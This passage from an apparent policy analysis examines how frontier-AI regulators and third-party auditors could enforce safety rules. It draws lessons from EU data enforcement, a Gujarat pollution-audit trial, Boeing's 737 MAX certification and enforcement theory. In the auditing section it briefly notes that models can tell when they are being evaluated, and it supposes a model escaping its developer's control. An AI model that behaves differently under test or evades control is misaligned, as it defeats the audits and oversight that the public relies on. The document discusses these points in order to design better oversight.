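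California's Attorney General has enforcement powers that Britain's AI Security Institute lacks, but less technical expertise. The two kinds of body could still help each other. A prosecutor can hire consultants or use another government's test results, provided that the experts can explain them in court.

No government can match what AI companies pay. Ordinary US federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, and the British institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. The California department's annual estimate would cover little more than one such award.

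A regulator can have fewer experts than the companies it oversees, because checking a safety test takes fewer people than building the model. Some experts will accept lower pay for public work, as the British institute's recruitment suggests. But a regulator needs at least a few people who can recognize a badly designed test, and those are the people the companies most want to hire.

### What happened under two earlier technology laws

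If capacity determines enforcement outcomes, a regulator that gets more staff should bring more cases and finish them sooner. Two European laws allow a rough test of this.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since May 2018. The authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters leads any cross-border case against it. For Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and many others, that authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which had about 110 staff at the end of 2018. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to the commission remained unresolved.

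The commission's staff had grown to about 250 by the end of 2024, and its fines had grown too. Between December 2020 and May 2025 it announced 13 fines or sets of fines against large technology companies, worth about €4 billion. Nine were against Meta or its subsidiaries. This fits the idea that an agency with more staff can enforce more, but the early inquiries would have finished around then anyway, so the extra staff may explain only part of the increase.

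Some of the largest fines resulted from other regulators disagreeing with Ireland. The Irish commission proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million for failing to explain how it used people's data. Its European counterparts objected, and the fine in September 2021 was €225 million. In 2023 the Irish commission opposed any fine for Meta's transfers of data to the United States. The European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities vote, overruled it, and Meta was fined €1.2 billion. The regulators disagreed about how severe to be, so hiring more investigators in Dublin would not have produced those increases. Critics suspected that Ireland was protecting an industry that brings it jobs and tax revenue, but the commission's positions would look the same if it sincerely preferred milder penalties.

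The fines have also taken a long time to collect. By the start of 2026, Ireland had collected about €20 million of the €4 billion, or 0.5 percent. The commission cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it, and companies have appealed the large ones. WhatsApp was still challenging its 2021 fine more than four years later. The appeals may be well founded, and it would be unfair to make a company pay permanently before a judge has heard its case. But the delay would make these fines a much weaker deterrent than their size suggests for our imaginary developer, which cares about when it pays.

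The Digital Services Act (DSA) makes very large online platforms assess and reduce the risks they create, such as illegal content and harm to children. The European Commission enforces these duties itself, as it does the rules for the most capable AI models. Christoph calls the DSA the closest precedent for the AI Office, but cautions that the DSA team had more staff and years of experience from competition cases.

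That team opened its first formal case, against X, within four months of the duties taking effect in August 2023. By the end of 2025 it had opened proceedings involving ten platforms. The first fine, in December 2025, was €120 million against X for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. X challenged it in court.

| | Irish enforcement of the GDPR | Commission enforcement of the DSA |
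|---|---|---|
| Duties began | May 2018 | August 2023, for the largest platforms |
| Time to first fine on a large technology company | 31 months | 27 months |
| Fines announced | About €4 billion in 13 rounds, to May 2025 | €120 million in one case, to the end of 2025 |
| Length of particular cases | WhatsApp, 33 months; TikTok's data transfers, about three and a half years; LinkedIn, over six years from complaint to fine | X, two years; TikTok Lite, 105 days |
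| Collection | About €20 million by the start of 2026; appeals hold up the rest | A company that appeals must normally pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee |

The stronger team reached its first fine only four months sooner. The comparison is rough, because the cases differ and the Irish commission also handles about 11,000 new cases a year from individuals. Still, it suggests that staff numbers do not determine how long a contested case takes. The Commission has to show a company its evidence and give it time to respond, and a court may review every step.

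The quickest result in the table took 105 days and involved no fine. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that paid users in France and Spain for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself within days. By August it had promised never to bring them back in the EU, and the Commission had made the promise binding. The threat of an immediate order achieved what a fine several years later could not have. TikTok could meet this narrow demand without giving up its main business, but an AI developer told to suspend its newest model might not be able to.

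Both records suggest that capacity is necessary but not sufficient. An agency must also be willing to use its powers, and the law must let its decisions take effect in a reasonable time. An AI regulator has less time than these agencies took. OpenAI released its preview of GPT-5.6 in June and GPT-6 Astra in September, so even a two-year case would end long after the model it concerned had been replaced.

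### Are a few large companies easier to supervise?

Frontier regulators have one clear advantage over the Irish commission. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and journalists, rivals and customers watch those companies closely. If the 40 people in the EU's safety unit supervised ten companies, each company would have a team of four, enough to get to know its models. Even eight people in California could read every framework and report that large developers publish. On this view, comparing an AI office's headcount with that of an agency that oversees thousands of businesses makes the office look weaker than it is.

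Outside scrutiny can help an agency enforce safety rules, particularly when it is checking a lab's published promises, but it works less well for what happens inside the lab. OpenAI is among the most closely watched companies in the world, yet its own staff missed the attack on Hugging Face, so a regulator would have had little chance of noticing it.

When there are only a few companies to regulate, each can also spend heavily on its defense. The Irish commission's largest cases were all against a handful of well-known firms, and the money in those cases is still tied up in court. Small businesses can rarely afford to fight for so long. When four officials spend years dealing with the same company, they may also come to share its assumptions, which is how cultural capture begins.

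American examiners supervise large banks continuously and can see confidential records that no AI regulator in the United States can demand. Yet when Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough.

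## Private auditors and who chooses and pays them

A government that cannot hire enough experts can make companies pay for private ones. Audit firms can offer higher salaries than an agency and can spend weeks inside a company. Illinois will require this from 2028, while California and New York only ask developers to describe how they use third parties (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Virginia has ordered a study of whether independent verification organizations (IVOs) would work (DLA Piper, 2026).

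The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no audit market that worked differently. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client, which can make audits too lenient even if every auditor is honest.

### How honest auditors become lenient

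Suppose a model has a 5% chance of escaping its developer's control in the next year. The evidence is ambiguous, so five honest auditors put the chance at 2%, 4%, 5%, 6% and 8%. Their average is correct. But a developer that knows roughly how each auditor thinks, perhaps from past reports or a sales meeting, can hire the one who will arrive at 2%. The published audit then understates the risk by more than half without anyone having lied.

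More competition among auditors makes this worse. If auditors' estimates follow a bell curve around the truth with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the lower of two estimates is on average about 1.1 points too low. The lowest of five is about 2.3 points too low, and the lowest of ten about 3.1. An auditor picked at random would also err, but would be too high as often as too low.

The auditor who said 8% then finds no clients, so either it closes or its staff sincerely decide that their method was too cautious. New firms copy the methods that win business. Price competition also favors less thorough audits, because an auditor that runs half as many tests can charge less.

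Credit ratings, which also depend on judgment, show a similar pattern. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) found that as the agency Fitch gained market share, its two larger rivals gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. Duflo and colleagues also cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

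Reputation can work against this. A developer that wants to reassure a bank or a government customer gains little from an audit known to be easy to pass, so it may pay extra for a strict one. A developer that needs an audit only to satisfy the law has no such reason to pay more.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to fix these incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to have outside auditors measure their pollution. It limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report. But plants still chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

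Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They left 240 plants under the old rules and made four changes for the other 233:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, a procedure called back-checking.
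- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the trial, the researchers also sent the engineers to some of the plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the back-checks found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

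The new system cut these false reports by 80%. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in wastewater. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, however, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties if auditors reported honestly. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. The average effect also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the reduction to about 0.11 standard deviations.

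The trial cannot show which of the four changes caused the improvement, because the researchers introduced them together. Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. But this compares one year with the next, so something else might have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that back-checks worked by themselves, since recently back-checked auditors became more accurate even at plants under the old rules.

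We have only reasoning to go on for random assignment and central payment. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even if someone carefully checked a sample of the readings. If nobody checked, an assigned auditor could take a bribe on top of the higher fee. A law that adopts only one of the changes therefore might not reduce false reports by 80%.

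Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits. The trial lasted only two years, and they warn that the engineers might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

### Few auditors and immature tests

More than 30 audit firms took part in Gujarat each year, but very few organizations could assess a leading frontier AI developer. In a critique of OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observed that most of what such a system would need, including institutions to do the assessments, does not exist yet. The late start of Illinois's audits gives the field about a year and a half to develop the expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

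Random assignment can still help when there are only three or four auditors, because it stops a developer from choosing the most lenient one. Each assignment would have to last longer than in Gujarat, though, because an auditor might need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client is expensive.

Back-checking is harder to transfer to AI. Two competent engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings, and the law sets a pollution limit, but two competent teams may reach different conclusions about a model because one spent longer trying to bring out its dangerous abilities. Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from ordinary use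 much better than chance. If an agency paid AI auditors to agree with a second team, the auditors would learn to copy that team's methods, including its mistakes.

Back-checks would work better for plain facts than for judgments. A second team could confirm whether the developer ran the tests it promised, whether the test environment had internet access, and whether the computer logs match the auditor's account. For judgments, it may help to state how deep the audit went. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, ranging from a short review of one system to continuous checking that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor.

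METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has come closest to doing this kind of work. METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees for its review of a risk report by Anthropic. Anthropic has since announced that it is giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. But METR does not present this work as auditing. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it explained that it had not meant to claim "to have audited anything" or to provide meaningful oversight.

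In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. An evaluator with its own donors doesn't need a developer's fees, but it still needs the developer's permission to inspect its systems. It may worry that the developer won't invite it back after a harsh report. Paying auditors from a central fund would not solve this problem unless the law also gave them a right of access.

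### What the FAA left to Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a bad reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane as safe but had left much of the checking to Boeing.

Boeing's arrangement with the FAA involved a deeper conflict of interest than an outside audit does. Starting in 2009, a unit of Boeing's own employees approved parts of its designs on the FAA's behalf. The unit had about 1,500 members, while the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to the unit, and that by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

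According to the September 2020 final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA officials who let Boeing leave MCAS out of the MAX pilots' manual did not know that the company had expanded the system. MCAS originally operated only at high speed. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the plane's horizontal tail about four times as far. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to agree to the omission the same day.

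In a Boeing simulator test in 2012, a pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. At least four of the employees who represented the FAA inside Boeing knew about this test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of employees in this role said they had felt undue pressure.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries, concluded in 2019 that the FAA's office had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and so could not independently judge Boeing's plans for checking it. The agency had delegated most of the work before it understood which parts were dangerous.

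Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and a manager who interferes with their work can face a penalty. Manufacturers must tell the agency about safety-critical systems, including ones that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate its findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond.

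These reforms suggest that AI auditors should report directly to the government and that a significant change to a model should trigger a new review. Such reviews are more urgent for AI than for aircraft, since developers modify their models far more often than Boeing redesigns a plane. Direct reporting might not be enough, though. The FAA had engineers who could have understood MCAS if someone had told them about it, but an AI agency without such staff might not understand even a full and honest report.

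### Who chooses and pays under the AI proposals

None of the American proposals copies the Gujarat package, and only the European one takes the choice of auditor away from the developer.

| Design | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who vets the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | Random draw | Central fund | State regulator, with back-checks |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Nobody in advance, though the law requires competence and bans financial ties |
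| FRONTIER Act, yearly compliance audit | Developer | Developer | Same as in Illinois |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Developer, among licensed IVOs | Not specified, but presumably the developer | Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | Evaluators certify themselves |
| EU AI Act, Commission evaluations | Commission | Commission | Commission |

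Illinois SB 315 forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it forbids making the auditor's fee depend on the result. These rules stop a developer from paying for a particular verdict, but it can still hire a more lenient auditor the following year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough, so a developer with a vague framework should pass easily.

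SB 315 requires developers to give auditors all the materials they reasonably need, but lets a developer ban copying, restrict note-taking and make auditors read documents on its premises. These limits are sensible for material that could help someone steal a model, but they make it harder to check the auditor's work later. The developer receives the report first and has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. Even officials who ask for access may see only a redacted version.

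Late amendments to SB 315 clarified the auditors' qualifications, the contents of an audit and the protection of company secrets. They addressed concerns from Anthropic, the safety group Secure AI, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency, according to the local news outlet The X Radio. The amendments alone are weak evidence of capture, because a safety group and a future regulator were among those who raised concerns.

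The FRONTIER Act takes Illinois's idea much further, as IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* observed of an earlier draft. The Act keeps a yearly compliance audit on much the same terms and adds the licensed IVOs for the largest developers. Under the bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary may license an applicant only after finding that it has shown its independence from the AI industry and that its plan for assessing models is adequate. Rules would require IVOs to disclose their funding sources and to audit the independence of their own staff and leaders.

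An IVO could lose its license if models it has approved fail, or if it misleads the government about its methods, departs from them in a way that damages its work, loses its independence or falls behind the technology. These grounds give IVOs a reason to be careful, but developers would still choose among them, so a cautious IVO could lose all its clients even if it kept its license. The bill leaves conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules and does not state how developers may pay an IVO.

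The FRONTIER Act does more to address the kind of failure seen at Boeing. An IVO must report at least every six months and send its full report to the government and the developer at the same time. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the IVO must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order another assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. This resembles a back-check, but it happens only if officials decide to order it, whereas random sampling would make every auditor expect to be checked.

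Lawsuits would do little to keep IVOs careful. The bill protects a licensed IVO from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. The only exception is for deaths or serious injuries caused by the IVO's willful misconduct, and a victim must prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, perhaps no firm would take the job, since one catastrophe could cost it far more than it would ever earn. But if IVOs can't be sued for carelessness, inspections of their work matter more.

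Anthropic's leaked draft also requires outside evaluators, but they could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Quartz (2026) reported that the company's public proposal in June had called for at least one "qualified independent evaluator". Under self-certification, nobody in the government would decide who is qualified. After criticism of the draft, Anthropic suggested that future proposals would address some of the draft's other problems.

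An evaluator's findings also need consequences. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal cannot block a model's release. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO cannot block a release either, but it must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The European Commission can appoint outside experts, who must be independent of AI providers. In 2025 it advertised contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with the safety of general-purpose models. Of the AI designs, this arrangement is the closest to the Gujarat system, because the developer neither picks the experts nor pays them. But the Commission does not have to evaluate every model. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice normally also have to bring in external evaluators, whom they choose themselves. The Code exempts developers that search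 and cannot find anyone qualified. This is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but developers could use the exemption to avoid external evaluation.

A small change to the FRONTIER Act would bring it closer to Gujarat's system. Large developers could pay into a fund, and the Under Secretary could assign each one an IVO for several years. The bill already charges them fees to cover the cost of registration. Developers would reasonably object that they should decide whom to trust with their secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Letting a developer reject an assigned IVO once, for a stated security reason, would address most of this concern without letting it shop around for the most lenient auditor.

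### Whether auditors should need a license

Cost is probably the weakest objection to licensed assessments, at least for the largest companies. The FRONTIER Act requires an IVO only for developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. If an IVO charged $20 million a year, its fees over three years would be 0.6% of that spending. The yearly compliance audit is harder to justify for the smallest companies it covers. A $5 million annual audit would be a heavy burden for a developer with revenue barely above $50 million over three years, even though the developer must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI to be covered.

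Delay is a more serious problem. The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses one that has room for a client, so if the office never licenses anyone, the duty never begins. The June draft of the bill gave the licensing job to the federal center that tests frontier models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and that center has had trouble keeping a director. Self-certification would avoid this delay, as would temporary licenses for organizations with a record of competent work. Officials could review those licenses once the rules were ready.

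Licensing can also keep newcomers out. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began to recognize certain credit rating agencies, but it published no clear criteria for recognition. By the early 2000s mergers had left only three recognized agencies, and Congress rewrote the system in 2006. The FRONTIER Act tries to keep the market open to new auditors by letting applicants propose their own methods and small specialist firms work as subcontractors. It also requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report yearly on barriers to entry. These provisions should help, though a new auditor would still have to persuade an official that every element of its plan is adequate.

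The last objection is that auditors or developers could capture the licensing office. Established auditors might lobby for requirements that only they can meet, or developers might press officials to remove a strict auditor. The power to revoke a license because technology has made an auditor's methods "obsolete" would be easy to abuse, since almost any method in this field will soon look dated. Published reasons and a right of appeal would make such abuse easier to challenge. The same Government Accountability Office report must also examine whether IVOs are independent of the industry, which gives Congress a chance to notice a problem.

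Without licenses, however, the government would have no simple way to remove an auditor that keeps approving unsafe practices. Gujarat's experience supports having that power but suggests that it isn't enough. Auditors there already needed a certificate from the regulator, renewed every two years, yet under the old rules they falsely reported nearly three in ten readings. Licensing can exclude people who don't know how to do an audit, but it does little to stop auditors from reporting falsely to please a client.

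## How officials choose whom to check and how hard to punish

Even when an audit report is honest, officials must decide whether a breach calls for a phone call, a fine or a lawsuit. No agency has time to pursue everything it finds, so its staff have to choose, often without any lobbyist involved. Their choices can be arbitrary, but the best studies suggest that taking away their discretion often makes enforcement worse.

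### Workload and blame

The political scientist Michael Lipsky studied teachers, police officers and welfare workers in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). These workers had more cases than they could handle properly, so they made people wait, relied on routines and favored cases likely to go well. Lipsky argued that these habits together become the policy that the public experiences.

Regulators ration their time too. *Understanding Disparities in Punishment* (Kang and Silveira, 2021) reports that in 2006–07 California's water regulators had one enforcement employee for every 109 permits in the Colorado River region and one for every 539 in Los Angeles. An employee responsible for 539 permits will probably pursue the violations that are easiest to prove. A small plant that files its reports late may then get a fine while a large plant with a complicated problem and good lawyers gets none,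 which would look like favoritism to outsiders.

Ambition can make officials stricter. *The Environmental Consequences of Pay Inequality* (Kalmenovitz and Chen, 2021) compared EPA offices using data on their lawyers' pay. Offices with larger pay gaps, where a promotion is presumably worth more, brought more enforcement actions and imposed higher penalties, especially for severe misconduct. Factories in their areas also polluted less.

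Agencies also have reputations to protect, as Daniel Carpenter showed in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the early 1960s an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. The episode made the agency famous for caution, and Congress gave it more power. An agency with that reputation has much more to lose from approving a harmful drug than from delaying a good one, because the people who die waiting rarely know that the drug would have saved them.

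In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency sped up its reviews of drugs for life-threatening diseases. Officials face pressure to be stricter when they are blamed for a visible disaster, and more lenient when they are blamed for blocking a product.

Suppose an official must decide whether to allow the release of a product. Delay would cost customers $50 million. Release carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $2 billion of damage, an expected loss of $20 million, so the public is better off with the release. But suppose the official rates outcomes by how much they dread them, with blame for an accident at 100 points and a quiet complaint from the company about a delay at half a point. Approval then carries an expected 1 point and delay only half a point, so the official delays.

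If the company runs a public campaign that raises the blame for delay to 5 points, the official approves the product. The official would also approve it if the chance of an accident were 4%, because the expected blame for an accident would be 4 points, still below 5. But the expected damage of $80 million would exceed the cost of delay. Nobody has bribed or persuaded the official in either case. Kang and Silveira cite work by the economist Clare Leaver showing that a wish to avoid public criticism can make regulators inefficient even without capture.

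### Going by the book

Officials can avoid blame by following the rules exactly. An inspector who waives a rule has to defend that decision if somebody later gets hurt, while one who insists on a pointless repair can cite the regulation. *Going by the Book* (1982), by Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan, describes the consequences. It argues that written rules cannot cover "the sheer diversity of the causes of harm" (quoted in Scholz, *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, 1984). An inspector who enforces every rule in a factory may miss the worst danger because it isn't in the rulebook, and may annoy the managers so much that they stop volunteering information.

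Scholz gives an example of flexible enforcement. Air pollution rules in California required a manufacturer to install a scrubber, a device that cleans exhaust gases. The company persuaded the local agency that switching to a thicker oil would reduce emissions more, and saved millions of dollars. A strict inspector would have insisted on the scrubber, which would have cost more and reduced emissions less.

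Companies can also exploit flexibility. Many of the workplace safety inspectors whom Bardach and Kagan interviewed could remember at least one company that had earned their trust and then used relaxed inspections to evade the rules. Officials therefore need a way to be flexible with companies that deserve it without rewarding those that cheat.

### Enforcement as a repeated game

Scholz models this problem as a game in which a company and an agency each choose without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are the company's yearly cost and the yearly cut in pollution. Scholz loosely based the numbers on real disputes in California for the cases where both sides cooperate or both fight, and made them up for the other two cases.

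| | Agency is flexible | Agency goes by the book |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies in good faith | $2 million; 100 tons | $4 million; 125 tons |
| Company evades | $1 million; 50 tons | $3 million; 75 tons |

If the company and the agency meet only once, the company saves $1 million by evading and the agency gets 25 more tons by enforcing the rules strictly, whatever the other does. So the company evades and the agency enforces strictly, and the result, $3 million and 75 tons, is worse for both than if they had cooperated.

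Repeated encounters change this if the agency follows a strategy called tit for tat. It starts out flexible, enforces the rules strictly in any year after the company evades, and becomes flexible again once the company complies. Suppose the company counts a cost next year at 80% of the same cost today, which Scholz considers typical for an industrial firm. In today's terms, complying every year then costs it $10 million, while evading every year costs $13 million, of which only $1 million falls in the first year. With these payoffs, compliance is cheaper whenever the company counts next year's costs at more than half of today's, which a firm close to bankruptcy might not do.

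However, forgiveness can make it profitable to cheat once. A company that evades once and then complies forever pays $10.6 million, only $600,000 more than one that never evades. If it could make an extra $1 million by cheating this year, for instance by releasing a product before a rival, it would be better off doing so and accepting the punishment.

### The enforcement pyramid

Tit for tat gives the agency only two options. The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a longer series of steps, which he developed in a 1992 book with the legal scholar Ian Ayres. His paper *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* draws them as a pyramid. At the base, where most enforcement should happen, officials try persuasion. If that fails, they send a warning letter, then seek a civil penalty, then a criminal one. At the top, they suspend a company's license and finally revoke it. Officials move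 up a step when a company refuses to cooperate and come back down when it reforms.

Scholz assumes that companies care only about money. Braithwaite thinks that most of them obey the law most of the time because it is the law, and that treating such companies as criminals destroys their goodwill. Both arguments support an agency that starts gently and punishes companies that cheat. Braithwaite also argues that persuasion is especially important where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

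The severe sanction at the top is not enough by itself to make the milder steps work. Braithwaite points out that some agencies' only effective power is to take away a license. Using that power to close a television station over a routine breach is politically impossible, so the station can ignore the threat.

Suppose a company saves $10 million each time it skips safety tests for a new product. After the first breach, the agency issues a warning. After the second, it seeks a $30 million fine, with an 80% chance of getting it. After the third, it tries to suspend the product, which would cost the company $500 million. By then officials can show that milder measures failed, so there is a 20% chance that they go through with the suspension.

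A second agency has the same powers except for the fine, so it can only send letters or suspend the product. Because it has no record of failed penalties, the chance that it will actually suspend the product after each later breach is 1%. The company's expected cost is therefore $5 million, half of what it saves by skipping the tests.

| Tests skipped in a row | Company's expected gain with the fine | Company's expected gain without the fine |
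|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 2 | –$4 million | $15 million |
| 3 | –$94 million | $20 million |

The company stops after one breach if the agency can fine it and never stops if the agency can't, even though both agencies have the same maximum sanction. The agency that can fine still lets the company keep $10 million from its first breach, because it begins with a warning. That warning should stay on the company's record for several years. Otherwise, the company could alternate between breaches and good behavior.

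Evidence for the pyramid as a whole is limited. In a survey of 96 Australian agencies, Braithwaite and his colleagues identified a group, including the country's central bank, that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. A strong threat may have made punishment unnecessary, or the agencies may have been too timid to act, and Braithwaite acknowledges that the data cannot show which agencies were effective. Researchers have better evidence on choosing whom to inspect and setting penalties.

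### Who should get an inspection

In Gujarat, where the trial of outside auditors took place, the pollution regulator also sends its own inspectors to factories. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the regulator chose the right factories to inspect. The regulator roughly doubled the number of inspections for a random group of factories and had to assign the extra ones by lottery. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of social policies, each factory in the group was guaranteed one inspection a year and had about a two-in-three chance of another in each of the next three quarters.

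The extra inspections improved compliance only slightly and found fewer extreme violators than the inspections officials had targeted. Officials inspected half the plants less than once a year but might inspect the plants they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections officials targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have.

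That figure comes from a model fitted to the trial's results, because the trial left the regulator's ordinary inspections in place. The study also found that officials had poor information about how much plants polluted. They chose which plants to inspect much better than a lottery would have, but much worse than they could have with good measurements.

Random inspections can still do some good. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces that received random safety inspections with 409 similar ones that did not. Injuries fell 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, though the range of uncertainty was wide, from 2.1% to 17.7%. The cost of injuries fell 26%, with no sign of lost jobs or sales. The Department of Labor's review of the study, which has the same title, rates the causal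 evidence as moderate. The researchers did not know which other workplaces had been in the lottery, so they built a comparison group by matching.

The same three researchers later studied a federal program with a proper lottery, covering 13,251 of the country's more dangerous workplaces. Being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. An effect that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time if inspections did nothing. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. This estimate is probably higher because it covers a longer period and because OSHA skipped some of the workplaces it had chosen and later inspected some it hadn't.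 An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so the agency spent between $1,400 and $4,300 for each serious injury it prevented.

Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using a statistical model to predict where inspections would help most. OSHA tends to pick workplaces with bad injury records, but The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) points out that a bad record doesn't prove that a workplace is dangerous today, or that an inspection would change much. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* adds that employers report their own injuries, so relying on injury records leads inspectors to honest companies and away from those that hide accidents.

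In Gujarat, officials chose which sites to inspect better than a lottery did, and in the United States a statistical model would have chosen better than a simple rule. In both cases the better method used more information about each site. But the researchers could measure the effects of inspections only because agencies had assigned some of them at random, so an agency has good reason to keep a small lottery even if it wastes some visits.

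### How steeply penalties should rise

The EPA punishes repeat offenders under the Clean Air Act more harshly. It can designate a plant a "high priority violator", which brings more inspections and larger fines until the plant fixes its problems. An oil refinery in Texas received this status in 2011 after a closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals. When the refinery had another minor release in 2012, the fine was double what it would otherwise have been. The refinery invested in better equipment and was removed from the status in 2013.

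Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated what would happen if the EPA fined all violators equally. If it collected the same total in fines, pollution damage would rise by 164%. To keep pollution at its current level, the EPA would have to collect more than six times as much in fines.

The advantage comes from giving plants time to fix a problem before fining them. Suppose 100 plants each develop a fault that costs $90,000 to repair. If the agency fines them $100,000 a year for every fault, the plants pay $10 million in the first year and then make repairs to avoid a second fine. If it fines them only for faults left over from the previous year, the plants have the same reason to make repairs but pay no fines. This example is simplified from one in Blundell and colleagues' appendix.

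Their example assumes that first violations are bad luck. If plants can prevent them by taking more care, leaving the first one unpunished gives plants less reason to be careful. The main estimates also come from a model rather than an experiment, although the model draws on 2.3 million quarterly plant records, according to the study's working-paper version. That version also found that steeper penalties for high priority violators would have little further effect, so the evidence supports escalating penalties but not making them as harsh as possible.

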